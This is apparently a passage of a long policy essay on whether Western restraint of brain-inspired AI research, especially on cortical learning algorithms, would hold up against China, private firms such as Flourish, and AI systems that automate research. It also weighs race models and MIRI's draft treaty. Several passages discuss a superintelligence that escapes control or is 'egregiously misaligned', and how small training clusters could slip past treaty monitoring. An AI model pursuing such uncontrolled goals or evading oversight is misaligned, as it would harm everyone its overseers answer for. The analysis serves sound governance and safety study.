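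### An AI with the Party's values

Zhu thinks an AI can't be general until it has values. People explore and learn because they want things, and he argues that language models have nothing comparable. His institute wants to build a "value-driven" system that sets its own tasks, and it has designed a test that includes five levels of value, from basic self-interest to the interests of the group. He also presents this as a solution to the safety problem, since a system with the right principles would need less correction afterwards. Caixin Global's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) still presents the idea as part of China's route beyond language models.

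Hannas and colleagues worry about who would choose an AI's values. Language models are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect or control them. An AI motivated by the Party's values would suit China's leaders much better, and could reinforce the state's ideology "potentially forever". In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) see an early version of this in Wuhan, where researchers are developing a simulation of society to help officials govern, and they find it hard to imagine a result compatible with Western freedoms.

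In the passages they quote, Zhu talks about "human value orientation" and trust but doesn't mention the Party. They infer that connection, which is reasonable given who funds his institute. But the inference concerns what Chinese developers may want to do, and nobody has shown that they can do it. AEI's *Our AI Race with China* cites the writer Cameron Berg, who argues that even heavily censored Chinese chatbots are difficult to keep within the Party's ideological limits. Zhu presumably agrees, since he proposes a different kind of AI partly for that reason.

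Byrnes's plan to publish research on innate drives also has a drawback in light of this worry. A developer who prefers an AI loyal to a government over a compassionate one could use the same papers.

### What Hannas and colleagues recommend

The January 2025 report ends by recommending government and institutional support for a "multifaceted approach to general AI" to replace the concentration on language models. It also recommends that the United States follow Chinese technical work through open sources, such as scientific papers, official funding notices and institutes' websites.

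The recommendation to support alternatives is the opposite of restraint. A funder who accepted it would pay for brain-inspired research because the research might lead to AGI, which is why Byrnes wants part of it to go slowly. A government could try to satisfy both sides by funding robotics, efficient chips and research on innate drives while refusing proposals on cortical learning. But if Byrnes is right, this would leave out the alternative most likely to work. Hannas, who says in CSET's *China's Next-Level AI Could Overtake US* that "competing approaches are needed", would probably find this compromise inadequate.

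Monitoring would suit Western funders who held back, because they would want to know whether Chinese laboratories were hiring the people and taking up the projects they had turned away. In 2021 Hannas and Chang proposed a national centre for this work outside the intelligence agencies, which they thought relied too heavily on secrets to notice trends in published science. The December 2025 report proposes that allies monitor China's progress together "as a basis for engagement and mitigation". Hannas and Chang's 2021 article also sought cooperation, urging the United States, its allies and scientists everywhere to draw China into "a strong safeguards regime".

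### Three claims in "China will do it anyway"

DMMF, a contributor to the EA Forum, noticed that people nearly always answer proposals to pause AI by saying that China will build AGI if the West doesn't, and asked for the arguments for this claim. One person replied that a Western slowdown might let China be more careful, because it would no longer have to keep up appearances. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, thought that its government and companies were under the same pressures as everyone else's. The two were partly answering different questions, because "China will do it anyway" can mean that China would continue its research, that it would speed up, or that a Chinese success would be worse than a Western one.

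A critic of restraint can point to a good deal of evidence that China would continue because its funding and staff don't depend on Western decisions. China approved a 15-year brain project in 2016, years before the current enthusiasm for language models, and CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes that foreign support is important to Chinese AI programmes but is not the main driver. There is less evidence about the search for the cortex's learning rules, the research that matters most here, because a programme could spend years on spiking chips without attempting it. Even if China did continue at the same pace, this would be a weak objection to restraint. The world would still do less of the research, and would probably find those rules later unless a Chinese group was going to find them first anyway.

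The claim that China would speed up is the claim about displacement, and supporting it requires evidence that Western restraint would change what Chinese funders and scientists do. For example, a Chinese ministry might cite a Western withdrawal to justify new spending, or an institute might recruit people whose grants had been refused. The CSET reports mostly show that China invested while Western companies were concentrating on language models, which one would expect whether Chinese officials had seized an opportunity or paid no attention to the West.

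Chip controls are better evidence that Chinese researchers respond to Western restrictions. But the controls made chips harder for them to buy, so they looked for ways to do without them. Refusing a research grant in America would not leave Chinese researchers short of equipment.

The Washington Times describes one attempt to recruit people working on brain-inspired AI. Bijan and Saied Tadayon, who run an American company with a brain-inspired method of recognising images, say that in 2018 they were offered $30 million for a fifth of the business. The man who made the offer told Bijan that the headquarters would have to move to China. The brothers refused, partly because they feared the Chinese military would get their work. A scientist who had just lost a grant might be more easily tempted, but we can't tell from one case how often that would happen.

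If the West has staked nearly everything on language models, as CSET argues, it has little brain-inspired research to give up, and restraint would barely change China's opportunity. If Western laboratories instead do enough of this research for their withdrawal to matter, China may be using their work. Hannas and Chang themselves wrote in 2021 that the Chinese programme "leverages ongoing U.S. research", so restraint might slow that programme.

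A critic who argues that a Chinese success would be worse has to compare it with a Western one. Evidence about Chinese censorship is relevant, but so is evidence about how American companies would use such a system and how careful they would be. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in 2019 that people should build superintelligence and asked why they should stop at the human stage. Several American companies have the same ambition. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

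### The progress of language models

Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge in language models. In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and software has checked many of the proofs line by line. A model that can do this can reason, whatever the mechanism inside it, so that premise is out of date.

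This weakens the case for funding alternatives to stay ahead, because the West's bet on language models now looks far better than it did. If language models do lead to AGI, Western funders could hold back on cortex research without giving up the lead. If brain-inspired methods turn out to matter, language models may help researchers find them, so the country with the best models would still have an advantage.

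Hannas and colleagues could reasonably reply that they had recommended the kind of thing that companies added to improve language models. Developers got much of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different solutions and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. The January 2025 report counts the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning among the earlier triumphs of brain-inspired AI, citing AlphaGo as an example.

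They could also point out that mathematics is unusually easy to check, which makes it ideal for this kind of training. Their December 2025 complaint is that language models learn from descriptions of the world instead of from the world itself, and a proof doesn't refute that. Language models may still turn out to be poor at controlling robots, or too expensive for some purposes, and that possibility would justify some spending on alternatives as insurance. This argument is more modest than the one about a Chinese lead, and a funder could accept it without paying for research on cortical learning.

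### Whether anyone could win

A country that builds AGI first wins only if the system does what that country wants. Many advocates of restraint think it won't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a scenario he takes seriously, in which a superintelligence would be "egregiously misaligned" unless researchers first made some technical breakthrough. Nate Soares, in Bateman and Soares (2025), argues that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and that the United States and China should act together to stop it. If they are right, it makes little difference whether a Chinese or an American laboratory is first, because neither would succeed in giving the system the values it wanted.

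Control might not be enough either. In *Winning Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner of an arms race would do next. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan to bomb Moscow at once might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to carry it out. Gwern thinks that people who want to win an AI race should have to name a plan they would really use, and that asking the AI for one doesn't count.

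The best reply is that nobody knows whether such a system could be controlled, and as long as there is some chance that it could, it matters who builds it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* accepts that some assumptions can justify racing when there is no coordination, but calls the argument sloppy and thinks anyone who makes it should deeply regret the race and try to find a way out.

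A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the assumptions. It values a controlled Western AGI at 1, a controlled Chinese one at *v*, and a loss of control at zero. If the West pushes ahead, it is assumed to have a 70 per cent chance of being first, and whoever is first has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control, so the expected value is 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). Restraint is assumed to lower the West's chance of being first to 50 per cent but give everyone more time for safety research, raising the chance of control to 60 per cent, so the expected value is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*). On these numbers, pushing ahead is better only if a controlled Chinese AGI would be less than a third as good as a controlled Western one.

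Someone who thinks Party values would last forever might choose a number below a third. Someone who thinks restraint would do nothing for safety research should push ahead whenever *v* is below 1. If Zhu and his colleagues wrongly believe that they can give an AI reliable values, they may build one that nobody controls. Western restraint alone would not prevent that, so advocates of restraint have to take China seriously even if they don't care who wins.

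## The case that restraint would not reach the research that matters

If Western governments and foundations stopped funding research on how the cortex learns, the work could continue in the West with private money. A New York start-up called Flourish has already raised $500 million to do it. AI developers may also find an equally efficient algorithm without neuroscientists' help, and some of the neuroscientists who lose grants may be trying to make AI safer. These objections apply whatever China does, but some weaken the case for restraint more than others.

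### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

Flourish came out of secrecy in June 2026. SiliconANGLE, summarising a Wired report, puts its valuation at $2.5 billion and says Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Other backers include Alphabet's investment arm GV, Lux Capital and Catalio, a specialist health care fund. Thomas Reardon founded the company with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Reardon created Internet Explorer at Microsoft, later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and sold Meta a company whose wristband turns nerve signals into computer commands.

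The founders want to find what they call the brain's "core algorithm" by mapping real neurons and their connections, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). They plan to equip their own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be the cortex's repeating unit. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* adds that they are looking for new algorithms, which could run on existing chips, and don't intend to build chips themselves. Byrnes hopes that almost exactly this research will keep failing for now.

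Flourish wants its system to run on 20 to 50 watts. SiliconANGLE cites the company's estimate that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which comes to roughly 600 watts. A 50-watt system would use about a twelfth as much power as one of these chips, while Byrnes expects researchers to need around ten such chips in practice. But the target is for a system in use, and training it could take far more power unless the company also gets it to learn with little power as it goes along.

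So far Flourish has shown investors a plan and a team. Before the deal closed, The Next Web noted that the company had not demonstrated a working model, a benchmark result or a product, and Tech Times found no working system in June either. Wired judged that Reardon and Williams don't really know how to build what they describe, according to a citybiz report reproduced in Simplify's *Flourish AI*. They reportedly expect a breakthrough within five years, by about 2031, which is near the early end of Byrnes's range. In the meantime they plan to sell a model that learns continuously on consumer devices and a memory system that reduces the data needed for training. Either product could make money even if the company never explains the cortex, and a company under pressure to earn money might shift its work toward them.

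Other private laboratories are trying to make AI more efficient without studying brains much, if at all. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as one of a growing group of "neolabs" that do research before they build products. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's neolab, raised about $1 billion in March. Investors put smaller sums into biology, for quite different purposes. *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (Garfinkle, 2026) covers a company that wants to use living neurons for some of a data centre's computing, which wouldn't require anyone to know how the cortex learns.

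### How far public money reaches

Grant conditions bind only the people who take the grants. Even if NIH refused every proposal on cortical learning, Flourish could carry on with Bezos's money. Spread evenly over five years, its $500 million would come to $100 million a year, enough for about a hundred of the team awards that the BRAIN Initiative advertised in August.

Refusing those proposals might even help the company. Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026) reports that Flourish had hired roughly two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March, so it could afford to hire many more. A postdoc who knew how to reconstruct cortical circuits and had just lost a grant would be an obvious recruit. She would probably get better equipment and higher pay, and would no longer have to spend months applying for money.

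Flourish also draws heavily on public research. Catalio's co-founder George Petrocheilos told citybiz that Flourish's concept came from MICrONS, the programme that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Jacob Vogelstein, another Catalio co-founder, conceived and led MICrONS, and his brother Joshua, a Johns Hopkins professor, co-founded Flourish. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* confirms that MICrONS was publicly funded, through IARPA and the BRAIN Initiative. If public funders did not pay for the next project on that scale, private firms would have to produce the data themselves. Flourish's plan to buy electron microscopes suggests that it is willing to, but half a billion dollars would not go nearly as far if it had to.

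Nobody can take back the data from the last project, however. The wiring diagram and its supporting data come to 1.6 petabytes, and the Allen Institute, which helped make them, offers them free to anyone. Two of its scientists, Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas, are already using them to study learning rules. They noticed that the diagram shows two types of excitatory synapses, the junctions through which one neuron stimulates another. They suspect that the two types learn differently and that a synapse can switch between them.

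To explore the idea, they built an artificial network that alternates during training between backpropagation, the standard method, and Hebbian learning. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units whenever they are active together, so it needs only local information. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that the team was close to releasing its findings, and Flourish will be able to read them because the institute is a non-profit committed to open science.

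A company that took over the field would at least publish less. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, asked AI researchers to stop disclosing ideas that could bring powerful AI closer, and asked their managers not to hire or promote people for open publications. He pointed out that most private industries publish far less than AI companies, citing SpaceX as an example. He expected this appeal to gain only a little time. Flourish's secrecy might stop gaining time as soon as it sold a device, because competitors could buy one and take it apart.

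A rule that covers only public grants would therefore not stop the search for the algorithm. It could still slow the search by denying researchers the next large dataset and reducing the number of people trained, although firms would hire some of the people already trained. Broader restraint would require persuading private investors too. This is easier because there are few of them, but anyone who has put money into Flourish now has a reason to disagree.

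### Whether AI needs the brain

Another objection is that the search hardly matters. Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, worked on MICrONS and was disappointed by how little it did for AI. In *Neuroscience → AI*, a talk to a National Academies forum, Patel (2023) asked why AI had "largely decoupled" from neuroscience. He accepts that AI took neural networks and reinforcement learning from neuroscience, but he has doubts about expensive experiments on brains. He thinks engineers don't need to understand intelligence deeply to build it, because they mostly need more data and computing power.

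He draws on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own ideas about thinking into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power later outperformed those programs. The history of the artificial neuron fits this view. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the original McCulloch and Pitts framework for describing nervous systems is "complete rubbish". Yet engineers who started from it built systems that hold conversations and solve scientific problems.

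There is some evidence that AI and neuroscience are still close. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) maps the neuroscience literature since the 1970s and concludes that the two fields continue to grow together. But the connection is strongest in research on neurodegenerative disease, and AI techniques developed in one part of neuroscience tend to stay there. This seems to describe neuroscientists using AI as a tool, which doesn't contradict Patel's complaint that discoveries in neuroscience rarely reach AI.

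Meanwhile, language models have continued to improve without much help from biology. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

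Byrnes doesn't think progress of this kind refutes him. In a June 2026 note, he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used to describe what he expected of language models, and compared the models to chess engines. Each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but chess engines "ain't gonna take over the world", he wrote. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

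This is a fair distinction, but it makes his forecast hard to test because almost any improvement is compatible with it. His clearest test is whether an AI can start a business and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A freelance project is far from that, but much closer than a game of chess, so the 2026 results should lower confidence in him somewhat.

If Patel is right that cortical research wasn't going to produce AGI, restraining it would do little good, and little harm to AI. His own advice to funders is close to restraint. On grant panels he has seen "jaw-dropping claims" about how an experiment would advance AI, and he wants panels to be much more sceptical of them. He suggests that neuroscientists who want to understand the brain should aim to relieve disease and improve human well-being, and "Leave AI out of it!" A panel that took this advice to save money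 would turn down many of the same proposals as a panel worried about AGI.

### AI systems that might find it first

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more certain than the exact figures. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

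Neither company measured the invention of new learning algorithms. But learning algorithms are convenient for an AI to look for, because it can read the published neuroscience, write a candidate as a short program, and train a small network to see how well it works, all without lab equipment or animals. Patel makes the related point that ideas from neuroscience are easy to try out in software.

Byrnes's estimates imply that training a brain-like AI from scratch would cost about $13,000. A search that made a thousand full attempts would then cost $13 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But if incomplete versions are as useless as he expects, an AI that tried a thousand of them might get only unimpressive results, with no hint of which version was nearly right.

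A recent proof counts against Byrnes's view that language models will help no more than search engines do. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, his own example of a problem that people had failed to solve. But mathematicians could state the hypothesis precisely, whereas nobody can yet state what the cortex computes, so an AI would also have to formulate the problem.

Byrnes also writes that he isn't sure he cares whether language models find the new algorithm by themselves. Even if they did, he would regard the world before that discovery as a lesser problem, one that most safety researchers are already working on, and would go on preparing for what comes afterwards. This is a sensible reason for Byrnes to continue his own research, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to hold back neuroscience, because that decision depends heavily on who is likely to find the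 algorithm first.

A small calculation shows why. The discovery happens at whichever date comes first, the one at which neuroscientists would make it (*N*) or the one at which AI systems would (*A*). If restraint delays the neuroscientists by *d* years, the world gains

min(*N* + *d*, *A*) − min(*N*, *A*).

Suppose that neuroscientists would find the algorithm in 2036 and that restraint would delay them until 2040. If AI systems would find it in 2033, restraint would not delay the discovery at all. If they would find it in 2038, restraint would delay it by two years. The delay would be the full four years only if AI systems would take until 2040 or later. Restraint might also make *A* a little later, because an AI that reads neuroscience papers would have fewer to read. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the two routes as independent.

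Some measures against AI could bring *A* forward. Byrnes warned in 2023 that a pause on very large training runs might speed up work on algorithms, because developers who can't add computing power look for ways to need less of it. If a government restricted both giant training runs and cortical neuroscience, the first restriction might cancel the effect of the second.

This objection shows that restraint can achieve less and that holding back neuroscientists would not be enough, but not that restraint is harmful in itself. Someone who expects AI to automate most AI research in the next few years should expect very little from restraint on neuroscience alone, while someone who agrees with Byrnes about language models can still expect several years of delay.

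### What safety research could lose

Neuroscience might also help make AI safe, and funders who held it back could lose that help. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault and colleagues published in November 2024, makes the fullest case for this. They argue that the human brain is the best available example of a general intelligence that mostly behaves acceptably around other people, and they propose seven ways to learn from it. A limit on research into the cortex's learning rules would affect some of these proposals much more than others. The last column gives a rough judgment of how much it would affect each one.

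| Proposal | How it might make AI safer | Effect of a limit on cortical learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Model the senses | Copy whatever keeps human vision from being fooled by tiny changes to an image | Small: it needs recordings from the cortex, but not its learning rules |
| Model a brain and body together | Build virtual animals that act as real ones do | Moderate |
| Simulate neurons in detail | Reproduce human-like behaviour from the biology upwards | Large, if the simulation has to learn |
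| Design better cognitive architectures | Give AI abilities such as judging what other people believe and want | Moderate |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Adjust a model until it represents the world more as people do | Small |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Find out what the brain's learning optimises, including its rewards | Mixed: rewards fall outside the limit, the cortex's own objectives inside it |
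| Apply neuroscience methods to AI | Work out what happens inside artificial networks | None |

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. In April 2025, Nature published a group of MICrONS papers, including one on a model that predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex will respond to new kinds of images. The first proposal needs this kind of sensory model. Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the roadmap, helped lead that work, which his group had begun before the roadmap appeared. Earlier experiments with mouse and monkey data had found that also training an image classifier to match brain activity makes it somewhat harder to fool. No leading AI company is known to use this method in its main models.

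The same work may also make AI more powerful. Patel, who generally doubts neuroscience's value to AI, listed large models of brain areas among the few projects that might advance AI. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* likewise predicts that MICrONS will inform AI models, and the prediction does not mention safety. A funder who pays for such a project to make AI more robust has to accept that others may use it to make AI more capable.

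Marblestone and Payne, who also co-wrote the roadmap, have since argued for mapping the brain's reward circuitry, which belongs to the sixth proposal and is close to what Byrnes wants. That research is still only planned. The seventh proposal has a longer record, though ideas have moved in both directions between neuroscience and AI. In one case Patel describes, researchers studying artificial image networks found units that respond where coarse detail gives way to fine detail, and other researchers then found neurons in the mouse visual cortex that do the same.

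The roadmap has mostly been followed by more proposals and continued work on existing projects. It is hard to point to a widely used safety technique that came out of it. Two years is a short time in neuroscience, so this is only a mild criticism, but it means that restraint would mainly risk possible future benefits.

A narrow limit would formally exempt most of the seven proposals, but they rely on some of the same people as the research the limit is meant to stop. Tolias hopes both to make AI safer and to build better networks based on the "canonical algorithms" of the cortex, and a laboratory that lost funding for the second aim would have fewer staff for the first. Some of those who left might go to Flourish, where investors are funding work on efficiency.

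That risk is greater because private investors favor research on the cortex, whose learning algorithm they expect to sell. It is much harder to see what a firm would sell after mapping the circuits that make a mouse want companionship, so that work depends on governments and foundations. If they cut funding for all neuroscience, private firms could replace some of the research on the cortex but would have little reason to replace the research on innate drives. Restraint would then lead researchers to understand the cortex's learning algorithm before the innate drives, which is the order Byrnes most wants to avoid.

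The harm to safety is therefore a decisive objection to a general cut, but a much weaker objection to moving the same money from research on the cortex to research on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Laboratories could keep their microscopes and many of their staff, so fewer people would have to look for jobs at start-ups. Some useful work on the senses and on detailed simulation would still suffer. Whether a funder should accept that loss depends mostly on how much time they think restraint can gain, and private firms and AI-run research are both reasons to keep that estimate low.

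## The case for agreeing limits with China first

A grant condition can't stop a company like Flourish, but a law could. Critics would accuse any Western government that passed one of handing the discovery to China, so some people who want AI research to slow down would rather negotiate with China first. They favour conditional restraint, holding back only as long as the other side does. If China and the West both kept such a bargain, neither would take up work the other had dropped, so the work could move only to third countries or to people who broke the law.

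### When a promise is enough

Whether the bargain would hold depends on what each government most wants. The table ranks four outcomes for the West, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in two common game-theory situations. China's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| The West presses on, China holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
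| Both press on | 2 | 2 |
| The West holds back, China presses on | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the West does better by continuing its research, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China doesn't. China reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking it. The two governments would need inspections, and penalties large enough to leave a cheater worse off.

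In an assurance game, both sides like mutual restraint best, so neither wants to cheat a partner who is keeping the bargain. But each still fears being the only one to hold back. If the numbers in the table stand for amounts and not just ranks, the West should hold back when it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold rises quickly as holding back alone gets worse. If that outcome were worth −8 instead of 1, the threshold would be 91 per cent. Inspections therefore help here too, by reassuring governments that already want to comply.

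Which game a government is playing depends mainly on whether it thinks it could control a very powerful AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, and that building AGI alone is worth 10 if it can control the result and −20 if it can't. Building AGI alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the government puts its chance of keeping control above about 77 per cent. Washington and Beijing could agree on every fact about each other and still be playing different games, because one trusts its engineers more to keep control. Someone who is certain that nobody could control the system has almost nothing to lose by holding back alone.

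Conditional restraint also needs a credible threat to resume, which is harder to make with research than with trade. A government can restore a tariff overnight, but a laboratory that lost its grant three years ago has also lost its postdocs, its animals and probably its best ideas. Resuming the research also would not punish the other side if it had already found the algorithm.

### How rivalry reduces caution

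Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI turns out well equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

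Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the other team gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The other team could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would earn it about that amount. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

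With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the winner's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

In the model, unilateral restraint by the leading team can raise the risk of disaster. If restraint halves the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A verified agreement could lower the risk. If inspectors held both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 could choose 0.7 and still win, even at full enmity, because the other team could not drop below 0.5 to overtake it.

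Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Talks in which two countries compared their progress without agreeing on limits could therefore make a race more dangerous.

The case for agreeing limits first assumes that safety work slows AI development. That is realistic for a company deciding whether to skip a month of tests, but much less so for research on innate drives, which neuroscientists outside the AI race can do and publish while the race continues.

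### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be a catastrophe. Its technical governance team has written a full treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely.

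They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If Asia Society is right that the gap between the best models has shrunk to two or three months, it would now catch up even sooner. Under a deal between only the two countries, a third party might take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for language models. Nobody knows who is closest to working out how the cortex learns, so nobody can say how long a Western pause in that research could last before others caught up.

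MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the fifteen articles. Under Articles II and IV, a developer would need approval for any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and could not do one above 10²⁴. For post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, the limit would be 10²³. To get approval, the developer would have to give the run's code, data and expected size to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree to the run, and the agency could pause it.

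The limits are severe. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

Articles V to VII would require each country to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The agency would also track new chips from the factory and check what their owners used them for. Anyone who cheated using 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

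Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms make small training runs more dangerous over time. Article VIII covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" or greatly increase a model's abilities. The agency could monitor a line of research or prohibit it. One precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Article VIII would clearly cover a working cortical learning algorithm that ran on a handful of chips, but it might not cover a paper about synapses in a mouse, so brain research would probably need more specific rules.

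Article IX requires each country to set up or empower an agency to enforce the research limits at home and document compliance. Article X adds confidential channels for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and it commits both countries to keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance. MIRI also cites the International Science and Technology Center, which offered Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work. The center may be the most useful precedent for neuroscience. A government that wanted to keep a specialist in cortical circuits from joining a start-up or a foreign laboratory could pay her to study the hypothalamus.

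A weakness of the inspections is that they need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. On that wording, either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The other country could still rely on its spies and any whistleblowers, and could withdraw from the agreement under Article XV with a year's notice.

Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join because the two leaders have so much influence and could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. If a country didn't join, Article XII would let signatories restrict its trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or if everything else had failed, they could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI defends this article by arguing that states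 have always acted against threats to their security, with or without a treaty. But allowing such attacks would surely lose the agreement some support.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of their draft. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would go without some useful AI, and inspectors might leak secrets. But the agreement would cover private firms, so an American government that signed it couldn't let Flourish do prohibited research, whoever funded it.

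### If ten chips are enough

Byrnes imagines a training run of about 2 × 10²² operations on ten H100s. Under MIRI's thresholds, that run would need approval, but it would be only a fiftieth of the size at which the ban starts. The cluster would also be too small to require registration. A developer who trained without approval would be breaking the law, but chip inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

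| Part of the draft | What it relies on | If ten chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits (II, IV) | Developers report large runs, or inspectors find them | They remain law, but a small team can easily ignore them |
| Monitored chips (V–VII) | Dangerous training needs many chips in a few places | They mostly fail |
| Research limits (VIII, IX) | Officials know who does the research and what it is about | They survive and have to do most of the work |
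| Whistleblowers and inspections (X) | Someone knows about a secret project and reports it | Whistleblowers still help, but inspectors need an address |
| Action against outsiders (XII) | Governments find a project in time | They can put pressure on a state but may never find a small laboratory |

The agency could respond by lowering the thresholds, and its director-general could do so for up to thirty days without the council's approval. But lower thresholds would soon cover ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so ten H100s match 30 to 100 such PCs. MIRI chose its thresholds partly to leave household use alone, and a treaty that required officials to count gaming computers would be very unpopular and probably unenforceable.

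Scher and colleagues think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. Greenblatt expects more gradual progress, in which the first brain-like systems need large clusters. If he is right, the chip rules would stay useful for longer.

If Byrnes is right, an agreement would have to rely mainly on monitoring researchers before they succeeded. A few dozen laboratories with grants, students and animal facilities would be easier to monitor than every computer in the world. An AI system searching published papers for the algorithm would be harder to monitor than those laboratories, especially if it used only a small part of a company's approved computing power.

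### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from agreeing such limits. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that in September they held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations. On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

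By the end of the visit they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

The White House fact sheet doesn't define an "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

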